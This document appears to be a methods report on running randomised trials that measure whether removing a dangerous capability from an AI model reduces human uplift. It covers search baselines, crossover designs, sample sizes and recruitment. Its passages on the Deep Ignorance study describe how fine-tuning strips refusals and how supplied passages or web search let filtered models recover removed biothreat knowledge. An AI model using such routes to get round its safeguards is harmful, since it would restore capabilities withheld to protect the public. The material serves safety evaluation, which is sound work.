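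Control tasks for agents have to be harder than control tasks for people with chatbots. If both versions finish every programming task, the trial won't detect moderate damage to the off version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of AISI's practitioner-level security tasks and 71.4% of its expert-level ones, and scores on programming tasks can get similarly close to the maximum. Difficulty for people is also a poor guide, because AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. A pilot should therefore give every candidate task both to people and to the on version working alone, and match target and control tasks on both sets of results.

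## Building a realistic search-engine baseline

Total uplift and residual uplift are both measured against the search-only group's result, so a poorly chosen search condition can make almost any model look dangerous or harmless. "Internet only" no longer describes that condition clearly enough, because a search engine may put an AI-written summary above its links, and other sites have their own assistants, such as Reddit Answers. Someone who avoids chatbots can still get answers from a language model. Ordinary links may also lead to pages written by a model, and readers often can't tell.

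Designers can block the summaries and assistants, but they can't remove machine-written pages from the web. The comparison stays fair because these pages reach every group, but its meaning depends on how accurate they are. If the pages are accurate, people with only a search engine already get some of a model's help second-hand and uplift shrinks, whereas if the pages are wrong, those people do worse and uplift grows. The more sensible approach is to accept the web as it is and record when the trial took place. Limiting searches to pages from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would avoid most of the problem, but it would also hide every recent paper that a real attacker could read.

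Designers also have to decide what counts as AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a control group always has some technology, including tools once called AI. A workable rule is to block any service that writes new text in reply to a participant and allow any service that finds existing pages. This allows ranked links and reverse image searches but blocks chatbots and AI summaries. The rule would also block translation tools, but an exception for them is reasonable because they add little information to the text they translate.

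### How Hong and colleagues built theirs

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good place to start because they published a list of what the internet group could use.

| Resource | Access for the internet group |
|---|---|
| Search engines, image search, ordinary websites, YouTube | Allowed |
| Public databases, preprint servers, online courses and textbooks | Allowed |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums, social media | Read only |
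| Chatrooms, messaging apps, email | Blocked |
| Chatbots and AI summaries in search results | Blocked |

The researchers supplied participants with laptops and smartphones and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. Each kind of block covers gaps in the other, such as when a phone bypasses the network block by switching to mobile data. Participants could use the devices only during the four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the subject at home. The two groups worked in separate spaces. The model group had the same internet access plus the permitted models, and couldn't use other AI tools such as Grok or Reddit Answers either.

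None of this could stop someone from opening a chatbot at home. When Hong and colleagues surveyed the internet group, 65 of the 76 participants said they had never used an AI tool during the study. Two had used one once, two had used one occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change the conclusions. Four is a minimum, since people may not admit to breaking a rule, but even if all seven who gave no answer had used AI, the total would be only 11 of 76, or about 14%.

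Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told participants without model access to search in Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, but anyone who forgot to switch tabs could still see one. They tracked model use on the study's own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue, plausibly but in a way nobody can check, that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

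Technical blocks are worth the trouble because participants can easily get a forbidden model. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that in a drug trial, by contrast, people in the control group probably couldn't obtain the drug even if they wanted it.

### The objection that real attackers ask for help

Critics of such tight restrictions object that a real attacker would post questions on forums as well as read them, message acquaintances and perhaps email a professor with a cover story. If people can get good help this way, a trial that forbids it will underestimate what they can do without a model and overestimate uplift. Banning such contact could also make the trial underestimate uplift, because a model might help someone write a more convincing email to the professor, or a knowledgeable friend might spot the model's mistakes.

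One proposal is to give every group all the tools a real attacker would have and vary only the model. The logic is sound because random assignment still makes the comparison fair, and the result applies to a more realistic situation.

Help from other people varies enormously and is hard to keep free of AI. Only five people in Hong and colleagues' internet group finished the core tasks, so the result could have changed noticeably if two participants had been helped by a relative who was a virologist. A stranger on a forum may also paste in a chatbot's answer, giving the participant AI help without their knowledge. Seeking outside help is also ethically problematic, because participants would be deceiving outsiders or asking them to help with tasks chosen because they resemble an attack.

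For a first removal trial, the restrictions are the better choice, provided that the designers describe the result as uplift for someone working alone. A later trial could add controlled human help, such as giving participants in every group 30 minutes each with a hired biologist who answers written questions without using AI. According to Paskov and colleagues, some uplift studies have already given their control groups access to human experts. The biologist would need to follow the same rules for everyone and record every answer, because the answers might supply the knowledge that the off version lacks.

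### Three baselines for three policy questions

Even without human help, there are at least three reasonable baselines.

**Search without AI** shows how much a model adds to what people can find themselves. It suits a government that wants to know how much language models have changed the threat overall. It is also the easiest baseline to compare across years, although the web changes.

A baseline of **ordinary search with AI summaries** shows how much a model adds to what anyone with a browser already gets. It is the most natural baseline for a member of the public today, but also the hardest to reproduce, because the search company can change the model behind its summaries at any time and two people who type the same question may see different answers.

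Comparing a new model with **search plus an open-weight model**, one whose weights anyone can download, shows how much the release would add to what a determined person could already run. This comparison may matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, since withholding it does little good if an equally helpful one is freely available. Researchers can store the weights, so this baseline is easier to reproduce than one that includes AI summaries.

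Whichever baseline the designers choose, people with the on and off versions need to have the same tools as well. The top row below repeats the earlier invented trial, and the other two rows show how it might turn out with the other sets of tools:

| Tools everyone has | No added model | Off version added | On version added | Gain from the on version | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without AI | 20% | 24% | 45% | 25 points | 21 points |
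| Ordinary search with AI summaries | 26% | 29% | 46% | 20 points | 17 points |
| Search plus an open-weight model | 41% | 42% | 47% | 6 points | 5 points |

The on version is the same model in all three rows. It adds 25 points for people who have no other AI but only 6 for people who already have a good open model, because most of the people it could have helped already succeed with the open model. The removal effect shrinks for the same reason, since someone who gets no help with virology from the off version can ask the open model instead.

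Strictly speaking, only the top row gives total uplift in the sense used so far, because participants in the other two rows already have a language model before the trial gives them another.

The open-model baseline appeals to developers partly because it makes their models look safer, but the argument for it is also reasonable. If the open model in the example were slightly better, the on version would add less than 5 points and could pass a 5-point margin with nothing removed. However, small increases can add up across releases. Suppose five developers release open models in turn, each raising the success rate by 4 points over the last. Every release passes the margin, but together they raise the rate from 20% to 40%. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Also comparing each model against search without AI would show the total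 increase.

The open model should be the one that helps people most on the trial's own tasks, which a small pilot can show better than a general ranking. It also shouldn't refuse the study's questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of removal by data filtering, notes that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods of protecting open models against tampering. An attacker with some technical skill could therefore train away the refusals. A complete novice might not manage this, or even have a computer that can run the model, so the trial's designers need to state whose abilities the baseline represents.

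O'Brien and colleagues also cite estimates from 2024 that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If so, an open-model baseline chosen at the start of a long trial could be out of date by the time the results come out.

Some removal trials can't use this baseline. The REX method described earlier makes its pairs from open models such as Qwen3.5. If the baseline is the original Qwen3.5, the on version will add almost nothing, because the two are nearly the same model. The trial would then test the removal method, and search without AI would be the appropriate comparison.

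Running all three baselines in full would take nine groups, which few teams could afford. A cheaper plan is to run the search-only, off and on groups without any other AI, then add one group with search and an open model. In the example, that group would succeed 41% of the time, compared with 45% for people with the on version. The 4-point gap measures how much better the on version is than the open model, but not how much the on version would add for someone who also had the open model.

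### When search supplies the missing knowledge

The best evidence that an off version can still use the removed knowledge once a search finds it comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The removal was unusually thorough, as the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what methods applied after training could withstand.

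The researchers then tested whether the models could use the missing knowledge when given it. They took 1,000 abstracts from scientific papers on the filtered subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Each model answered them once from memory and once with a prompt that included a passage containing the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well with the passage.

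This is strong evidence that removing facts from a model doesn't stop it from reading about them, but weaker evidence about how much search would help a person with an off version. The researchers supplied the right passage, which a participant would have to find, and designed the questions to be easy to answer with it. A real task might require combining several papers that disagree, and a model that was never trained on the field could be much worse at that. Like the GRAM models, these models had no instruction training.

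O'Brien and colleagues found a way to block this route. They combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, and the resulting models resisted answering even when given the passage. But a model that can't use a page on virology has lost more than its knowledge of virology, so a removal trial using such a model would test two safeguards at once. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also soon undid the circuit breaking, and no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained a model on the dangerous subject and gave it the passage.

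#### Search inside the model or in a separate browser

How people combine the model with search could matter as much as how completely the capability was removed. A model with built-in search can look up missing information and use it in its answer. If search is only available in a separate browser, the person has to realise that something is missing, find the right page and paste it in. Novices may not realise that anything is missing, particularly if the model with the capability removed gives a confident wrong answer.

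To measure the difference, designers can test both versions with both arrangements. Everyone keeps the separate browser, and half the people with each version also have search inside the model. In an invented trial, the success rates might be:

| | Separate browser only | Search inside the model as well |
|---|---|---|
| Off version | 24% | 36% |
| On version | 45% | 48% |
| Removal effect | 21 points | 12 points |

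Built-in search raises the success rate by 12 points for people using the off version and by 3 points for people using the on version, so it cancels 9 of the 21 points that removal took away. If the search-only group succeeds 20% of the time, built-in search also raises residual uplift from 4 points to 16, far above a margin of 5.

Both versions need built-in search for this comparison. If only the off version had it, the trial would show a removal effect of 45 − 36 = 9 points. The search tool should also have the same blocks as the participants' browsers. If it returns AI summaries that participants can't see in their browsers, the people with a model will also have a better search engine.

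If the budget covers only one arrangement, that arrangement should match the product the developer intends to release. If the off version will be released with a web search tool, it should be tested with that tool. Testing it without the tool would produce a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the released product. If the weights will be public, it is safer to test with built-in search, since users can add it themselves.

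An inexpensive test before the trial can show whether the off version has trouble finding knowledge or using it. The researchers give it the trial's tasks on its own, first with no documents, then with live search, and finally with the right page already in the prompt. If it solves 10%, 25% and 70% of them respectively, it can use the knowledge well but is bad at finding it. A person who searches skilfully could then help it a great deal, and a better search tool could raise residual uplift without any change to the model. If it solves only 15% even with the right page, search is unlikely to restore much of the removed capability.

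### A specification that another team could repeat

The summary of RAND's cybersecurity trial describes its control groups as "without AI access". That is enough for a summary, but another team could interpret it in several ways. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested agreeing on standard toolsets for common settings and stating which existing technology or way of working the model replaces. For a biology trial with search but no AI, a reproducible specification could look like this.

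| Item | What the designers fix and publish |
|---|---|
| Dates | The first and last day of work, with all groups working over the same period |
| Search engine | One named engine, its language and region, with results limited to links and personalisation off |
| Devices | Study laptops and phones only, with the browser version and installed extensions |
| Blocked services | A dated list covering chatbots, AI search engines, browser and writing assistants, and AI features inside other sites |
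| Contact with people | Forums read only; email, messaging and chatrooms blocked |
| Paid databases | The exact journals and databases, with the same access for every group |
| Time | Total hours, the limit for each task, and no work on the subject between sessions |
| Search training | The same number of hours as the training on models, with the teaching materials |
| Logs | Every query, page opened, blocked attempt and passage pasted into a model, with times |

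Search results change during a trial, so dates alone can't show what participants saw. During Hong and colleagues' trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released and became available to the model group. Search engines can change just as much without any announcement. As a simple precaution, researchers can run the same set of about 50 task-related queries on a study device every week and save the results. If an AI summary starts to appear in the fifth week, they will know when the problem began.

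A list of blocked services goes out of date for the same reason. Before the trial and once a week during it, a staff member should spend an hour on a study laptop trying to get an answer from an AI tool by any route. The team then blocks whatever worked and adds it to the list with the date.

Access to paid papers is easy to overlook. Hong and colleagues' list mentions open-access databases and textbooks but not journal subscriptions. If a model learned from papers that participants can't open, part of its uplift comes from giving them paywalled information. Whether to provide subscriptions depends on the attacker the trial represents. A university student would normally have them, but a person working alone might not. If the designers are unsure, giving everyone access is the better choice because it makes the difference between the groups depend less on who can open a paper.

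If the model group is trained to use its main tool, the search-only group should be too. Hong and colleagues gave both groups four hours of training on models but describe no equivalent for search. Using the web well may improve results. In their internet group, the odds of succeeding at cell culture were about 1.6 times as high for each standard step up in YouTube searching (a range of 0.99 to 2.67), compared with 1.08 times in the model group. The difference between the groups could be chance, and keener people may both search more and succeed more. Even so, leaving the search-only group untrained could make the model look more useful than it is. The training should cover choosing search terms, finding the full text of a paper and judging whether a source is reliable, using examples unrelated to the trial's tasks.

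Hong and colleagues recorded activity with monitoring software and a browser extension that tracked time on each site. A removal trial should also save a copy of each page that participants open, in case it changes or disappears. Researchers can then check whether someone using the off version found the removed knowledge online and pasted it in just before solving a task.

Logs from study devices can't capture what participants do at home, so researchers also have to ask them about it. Several people Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using forbidden tools without losing pay. The questions should cover AI summaries and assistants inside other sites as well as chatbots, because a participant who read an AI summary on a personal phone may not think of that as using AI.

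## Choosing a crossover or separate groups, and the sample size

Once the designers settle the tasks and tools, they have to decide whether each participant works under one condition or all three. Testing each person under all three can cut the number of participants needed by a factor of five, but people remember what they learned under one condition when they move to the next.

"Paired" can refer to three things in these trials: the on and off versions of a model, which differ in one capability; tasks matched for difficulty; or results from the same person. A trial with a pair of models can still give each version to a separate group, as in the trials described so far. In a crossover design, each participant works under every condition in random order, and the researchers compare that person's results across conditions.

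### A crossover with three conditions

Three conditions can come in six orders, and the designers randomly assign equal numbers of people to each.

| Order | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search only | Off version | On version |
| 2 | Search only | On version | Off version |
| 3 | Off version | Search only | On version |
| 4 | Off version | On version | Search only |
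| 5 | On version | Search only | Off version |
| 6 | On version | Off version | Search only |

In a balanced crossover with three conditions, each condition comes first, second and third equally often, so practice and tiredness affect all three alike. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) used all six orders to compare people working unaided, with paper instructions and with an AI agent on practical jobs such as making tea and applying a tourniquet. Each person did the same job three times, once in each condition. A removal trial can't repeat a task this way, because someone who finds an answer with the on version still knows it when they later use the off version.

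Participants therefore need a new set of tasks in each session, and the sets have to rotate as well. If everyone used the on version with the easiest set, higher scores from easier tasks could be mistaken for uplift. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) dealt with this in a crossover with two conditions and two programming tasks by varying the order of both, which made four sequences. With three conditions and three task sets (A, B and C), designers can combine the six condition orders above with the task orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B to make 18 schedules.

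Rotation keeps the comparison fair even if one set is harder, but large differences in difficulty add noise. A pilot can reduce them:

1. Write more tasks than the trial needs, and give each pilot participant a random selection.
2. Measure each task's success rate with search only and with the on version, because two tasks can be equally hard with a search engine and very different with a model.
3. Drop the tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails, and divide the rest into sets with similar averages under both conditions.
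4. Try the finished sets on new people, since some tasks will have looked easy or hard by chance.

The match will only be rough. If 30 people attempt a task and 40% succeed, the true rate could easily be 17 points higher or lower. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants. Agents could cheaply expose broken instructions or unintended shortcuts, but they poorly predict how hard people will find a task. Other interviewees suggested shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of preparing them over many trials.

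### What people carry over

*Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (2026) says that crossovers suit stable or reversible outcomes, provided researchers can deal with carry-over, the effect of an earlier condition on later results. In a drug trial, researchers can often wait for the first drug to leave the body, but in an uplift trial they can't make participants unlearn what they learned from the model with the capability on.

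Suppose half the participants use the on version first and the other half use the off version first. In the first session, 45% succeed with the on version and 24% with the off version, a difference of 21 points. In the second session, the people who now have the off version remember some of what they learned from the on version, and 36% of them succeed. The on version's rate is still 45%, so the difference is 9 points. Averaging the two sessions gives a removal effect of 15 points instead of 21.

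According to *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), when there are two conditions, the average over both sessions is off by half the difference in carry-over between the two orders. In the example, the difference is 12 points, so the error is 6. Equal carry-over in both orders causes no error. If everyone improved by 5 points in the second session, whichever version they had used first, the estimate would still be 21.

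Carry-over from the on version makes removal look less effective than it is, which a cautious developer might accept. Carry-over from the off version is more worrying because it can hide residual uplift and make an unsafe model look safe. Suppose people learn enough from the off version to score 4 points higher when they later have only search. Search comes after the off version in three of the six orders, so the average search score rises by 2 points, and a true residual uplift of 4 points is measured as 2.

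Liu and Zhang show that it is a mistake to test for carry-over and average the sessions if the test finds none. Under conditions typical of social science, the test for carry-over has less power (a lower chance of detecting a real effect) than a test of the treatment itself using only the first session. A study large enough to rule out carry-over convincingly would usually not have needed a crossover. The procedure also makes results look more certain than they are. In calculations based on one published survey experiment, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so 92% of the time when there was no carry-over gap and as little as 43% when there was one.

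They recommend arguing from the subject matter that the gap is small, then showing how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, an estimate six times its standard error (its typical chance error) stays statistically significant unless the gap is at least 1.35 times the estimate. Such a result could support a claim that the on version beats the off version. For residual uplift, the size of the effect also matters, so designers should add half the largest plausible gap to the top of the estimated range before comparing it with the margin. If the range ends at 8 points and search could have gained 6 points from carry-over, they should compare 11 points with the margin.

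### When to rule out a crossover

A long laboratory course, like the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, is unsuitable for a crossover. Someone who learned to grow healthy cells with the on version could still do it with the off version. Three such courses in a row would also take 24 weeks, and people who dropped out early would have no results to compare between versions.

Short written or computer-based problems are more promising for a crossover if each one needs different facts. For example, knowing why one experiment failed may not help much in diagnosing the next. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes studies in which people do one problem-solving task with an AI assistant and then a similar one without it. The researchers chose similar tasks because they wanted to measure what people retain. A crossover instead needs tasks that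 are equally difficult but share as little knowledge as possible.

Fresh tasks don't remove all carry-over. For instance, the basic skills and motivation that chatbots apparently gave novices in RAND's trial would last into later sessions. Participants who hand the whole job to an agent probably learn less. To limit carry-over further, designers can block access to old conversations and notes and leave a few days between sessions.

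Carry-over can also differ between groups of people, which *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* examines in simulations. A single session might teach beginners lasting basic skills that experts already have. A crossover could then give misleading results for the beginners in a trial, even if it is acceptable for the experts.

Always putting search first, the off version second and the on version last would keep participants from using a weaker tool after a stronger one. But practice would then raise the on version's result most and tiredness would lower it most, and the researchers could not separate either effect from uplift.

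### How many people a score needs

Once designers have chosen the smallest effect they want to detect, they can calculate the minimum number of participants they need. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that there is no objective way to find the optimal size of an uplift study, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe how people work with a model.

The calculation for a continuous score, such as marks out of 100, uses four quantities:

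- s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary between people.
- d is the difference between two conditions that the trial should be able to detect.
- r is the correlation between the same person's scores under two conditions. It is 0 if one score says nothing about the other and 1 if it predicts the other perfectly.
- z depends on how certain the designers want to be. For a two-sided 5% test (one that looks for a difference in either direction and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none) and 90% power, z is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24.

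With two separate groups and N people in total, each group has N/2 people, and the variance (the squared standard error) of its average score is 2s²/N. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the two, 4s²/N. The trial has the desired power if d is z times the square root of that variance. Squaring and rearranging gives

N = 4s²z² ÷ d²

In a crossover, each person supplies a difference between two scores. The variance of that difference is s² + s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r), so averaging over N people gives 2s²(1 − r)/N. The same steps then give

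N = 2s²(1 − r)z² ÷ d²

If d is half a standard deviation and r is 0.6, the designers need about 168 people in separate groups or 34 in a crossover. Even if r were zero, the crossover would need only half as many people as separate groups, about 84, because each person does the tasks twice. The correlation reduces that number to 34.

These totals are for two conditions. A third group of the same size raises the total for the separate-groups design from 168 people to 252. The crossover still needs about 34 people, but each does a third session. Recruiting 36 would put two people on each of the 18 schedules.

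Kelly and colleagues recommend planning for smaller effects, of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, when there is no earlier evidence. They also recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5%, because false positives could mislead such a new field. Both choices require a larger trial. The table gives the total number of participants needed for two conditions with 90% power.

| Effect to detect | Two-sided test | Separate groups | Crossover, r = 0.6 |
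|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 5% | 168 | 34 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 0.5% | 418 | 84 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 0.5% | 743 | 149 |

A correlation of 0.6 may be optimistic. Liu and Zhang found a median of 0.27 for a closely related measure across 30 outcomes from published social science experiments. At that value, the crossover in the top row needs 62 people instead of 34. Answers to survey questions may vary differently from scores on skilled tasks, so designers should estimate r in their own pilot. They can also raise r by giving each person several tasks under each condition and averaging the scores, which reduces the effect of luck on any one task. If single tasks have a correlation of 0.27, averages over four tasks have a correlation of about 0.6.

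If carry-over turns out to be large, the first session of a crossover can also be analysed on its own as a valid trial with separate groups. But in the example with 34 people, only 17 would have used each version in that session, and the power would drop from 90% to about 31%.

For tasks where carry-over is a serious concern, a useful compromise is to have everyone first do a set of tasks with search only, then randomly assign people to search, the off version or the on version for the rest of the trial. Everyone has the same first session, so Liu and Zhang's problem of unequal carry-over does not arise. The first score also measures each person's starting skill, and adjusting for it multiplies the number of people needed in separate groups by 1 − r². If r is 0.6, that number falls from 168 to about 108. Kelly and colleagues also recommend measuring performance before random assignment and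 adjusting for it.

### Crossovers for experts

A 2026 proposal, made in response to the trial by Hong and colleagues, would use crossovers for experts because they differ so much in skill. Researchers would group experts by degree and years of experience. Each expert would do one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with both the internet and a model. Half the experts would start with the model and half without it.

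Random assignment makes a comparison between separate groups fair, but wide differences in skill still make the estimate imprecise, even with perhaps 100 experts. Suppose that 60% of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences in skill and 40% from chance, as in the example with r at 0.6. Separate groups then need 168 people, and a crossover needs 34. If the variance due to skill triples, separate groups need 370 people to detect the same difference in marks, while the crossover still needs 34 because each person's skill cancels out.

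Experts are also expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students in a legal study because practising lawyers cost too much. The argument for a crossover is strong when the choice is between 34 specialists and several hundred substitutes.

A crossover compares people with themselves, which cancels differences in skill but not differences in how much they gain from a model. If the on version helps cell biologists a great deal and virologists hardly at all, the average gain depends on how many of each the designers recruited. Experts also have narrow specialisms, so of two tasks that are equally hard on average, a particular person may find one trivial and the other impossible. This lowers r and makes the reduction in sample size smaller.

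### Showing that residual uplift is below the margin

The margin is the main reason a removal trial needs many participants. In the earlier invented example, the success rates are 20% with search only, 24% with the off version and 45% with the on version. The true residual uplift is therefore 4 points, the difference between the off version and search only. If the margin is 10 points, the sample size depends on the 6-point gap between the residual and the margin.

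For success rates, the number of people in each group is

n = z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (distance)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The designers need to guard only against a residual that is too high, so they can use a one-sided 5% test. With 90% power, z is 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926, and its square is 8.56. The part in brackets is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.3424. The result is 8.56 × 0.3424 ÷ 0.06², or about 815 people per group.

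The other comparisons in the same trial need far fewer participants. All sample sizes in the table are for 90% power, with two-sided 5% tests in the top two rows and one-sided 5% tests in the others.

| What the trial should show | Success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The on version beats search | 45% and 20% | 69 |
| The on version beats the off version | 45% and 24% | 103 |
| Residual uplift is below 10 points | 24% and 20% | 815 |
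| Residual uplift is below 5 points | 24% and 20% | about 29,300 |

A trial with 103 people per group could therefore show that removal works without coming close to showing that the remaining uplift is acceptable. No one could run a trial as large as the last row requires. If the true residual were zero instead of 4 points, a 5-point margin would need about 1,100 people per group, which is very large but conceivable. A developer who expects to meet a strict margin needs a removal that leaves almost no uplift, because no realistic trial can distinguish 4 points from 5.

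Three groups of 815 would total 2,445 people. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. RAND's cybersecurity trial had 157. The designers can save some money by reducing the on group to about 65 people, which would be enough to compare with 815 in each of the other groups and would bring the total down to about 1,700.

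Giving each person more tasks reduces the sample size much further. Suppose everyone attempts ten short tasks under each condition, and the correlation between one person's results on any two tasks is 0.27. The search and off groups then need about 280 people each instead of 815. A crossover between search and the off version would need only about 60 people in total. These are best-case figures because they assume that the off version helps everyone equally and that nothing carries over between conditions. They also apply only to tasks like the ten chosen.

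### When the expected success rates are wrong

All these calculations depend on success rates that nobody knows before the trial. Hong and colleagues based theirs on simulations from pilot work. They assumed success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production among people with only the internet, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% among people with models. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, the internet group would have a 13% chance of completing all three. Hong and colleagues assumed that people who were good at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%, compared with 40.4% for people with models.

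The researchers needed about 75 people per group to detect that difference with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test. They aimed for 160 in total to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153. Subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records were more pessimistic, predicting success rates of 12% and 27% in the two groups. If those predictions had been right, the trial would have had about 77% power.

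In fact, fewer than 7% of people in either group completed the sequence. Using the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, to about 17%.

They published these figures alongside their result, as recommended by *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Without the figures, a reader could easily take the lack of a difference as evidence that the models did not help.

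Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A small pilot is a weak basis for planning. If 4 of 20 people succeed, the true rate could be from about 8% to 42%, and even if 12 of 60 succeed, the range is still 12% to 32%. Designers should therefore calculate the sample size for both ends of the range, not just for the pilot's result.

Researchers can also recruit in waves and check the overall success rate after the first wave, without looking at each group's results. If the rate is much lower than expected, they can enlarge the trial or restart it with easier tasks. Hong and colleagues randomised everyone in a single batch, so they had no later wave to enlarge when the low success rates became clear.

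## Recruiting, training and blinding participants

Even a large trial will give misleading results if participants can't use the model well or can tell which version they have. The fullest account of these practical problems comes from Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 and revised the paper in May 2026. (RAND published an account of the same interviews, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), as a working paper that may not have been peer reviewed.) Seven of the studies the interviewees discussed dealt with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The proposed remedies are mostly advice from experience, not methods that have been tested against each other.

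| Problem | What goes wrong | Remedies the interviewees proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in participants | Researchers can't recruit attackers, and volunteers have different motives | Study real users during staged product launches; reweight the results; state who the participants represent |
| Uneven skill with AI | The same model helps a practised user more | Measure skill, select or stratify on it, give training, adjust for it afterwards |
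| Models changing mid-study | Participants use different models under the same name | Fixed copies of the model with version labels |
| Leakage between groups | People share answers or use forbidden tools | Separate rooms or schedules, locked-down laptops, monitoring, an amnesty |
| Expectations | People who know they have AI may work differently | Hide the groups from assessors and analysts |

The remedies for relying on stand-in participants are the weakest. Researchers can study a product's real users by launching it in stages and comparing people who have it with those still waiting, but a developer can't release a dangerous model this way to see who misuses it. RAND used volunteers to represent lower-skilled attackers, and a removal trial will have to do something similar.

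Model updates during data collection should be much less of a problem in a removal trial, because the designers freeze both versions. One interviewee, who depended on a hosted model, noticed that it refused more requests after an update, and could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches every participant with a model at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result no longer applies to a single model. The comparison itself may not be fair if only some of them get the update. When Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, Zhang and colleagues let participants use it. Only 11% did, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

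Leakage could do more damage. Suppose a tenth of the off group in the invented trial got answers from friends in the on group and succeeded at the on group's rate. The off group's success rate would rise from 24% to about 26%, and residual uplift would rise from 4 points to 6, enough to fail a 5-point margin. Recruiting from several places, so that few participants know each other, is an easy precaution.

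### Screening and balancing the groups

Hong and colleagues screened out people with much practical experience, but half their participants came from biological fields. For a removal trial, knowledge of the removed subject matters more than practical experience. A short test of harmless questions from that subject can identify people who already know the removed material, as long as it gives no hints about the trial's tasks.

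Skill with AI is harder to measure. In the laboratory trial, people's ratings of their own experience with language models did not predict success at cell culture. The odds of success were 1.05 times as high for each standard step up in experience (range 0.75 to 1.48). Biology experience was no better a predictor, at 1.02 times, but non-verbal reasoning was much better, at 1.91 times (1.24 to 2.94). Questionnaires alone therefore seem a poor way to balance the groups, at least among beginners like these.

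A practical test would probably work better. Applicants could spend 20 minutes using an ordinary model on a problem unrelated to the removed subject, with a mistake planted in one of the documents. The researchers would score whether each applicant gave the model the information it needed, asked useful follow-up questions and noticed the mistake. They should give all such tests before random assignment. Hong and colleagues gave their reasoning test at the end, when only 127 of the 153 participants took it, so they could not use the scores to balance the groups.

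To stratify the randomisation, researchers sort people into categories, or strata, by their scores, then randomly assign the people in each stratum to conditions. Dividing both subject knowledge and AI skill into high and low gives four strata. For trials with fewer than 500 people, Kelly and colleagues advise assigning people in blocks within each stratum. With three conditions, a block of six contains two places for each condition in random order. If a stratum has 20 people, the first 18 are split evenly between the conditions. At worst, the last two are assigned to the same condition, giving groups of 8, 6 and 6.

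Hong and colleagues stratified only by morning or afternoon session, to ensure there was enough laboratory space. By chance, 12 people in the model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the internet group. The groups were similar overall, and this difference may not have mattered. But in a removal trial, a similar imbalance in virology knowledge between the on and off groups could easily be mistaken for an effect of the removal.

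Stratifying by two variables is enough for most trials. With more, some strata will contain only a handful of people, and it is simpler to adjust for the other variables in the analysis.

### Paying for success

A removal trial should pay participants for results as well as for their time. An attacker wants to succeed, but a volunteer paid only by the hour earns the same after giving up. That volunteer might accept a poor answer from the off version when a determined person would have kept searching, which would make residual uplift look smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol, but they do not describe the bonus as depending on success at the tasks.

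Paskov and colleagues warn that paying for results can tempt the control group to cheat, so trials with larger bonuses need stricter blocks on forbidden tools. Paying for results also makes people's earnings depend on the condition they happened to get. With ten target tasks and $50 for each success, the average person in the invented trial would earn $100 with search only, $120 with the off version and $225 with the on version.

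A fairer scheme pays a small amount for each solved task and a larger bonus to the top third of participants in each condition, so that people compete only with others who have the same tools. Control tasks should pay the same as target tasks, or participants will neglect them. In a laboratory, anyone who breaks a safety rule to save time should lose the bonus.

### Access is not skilled use

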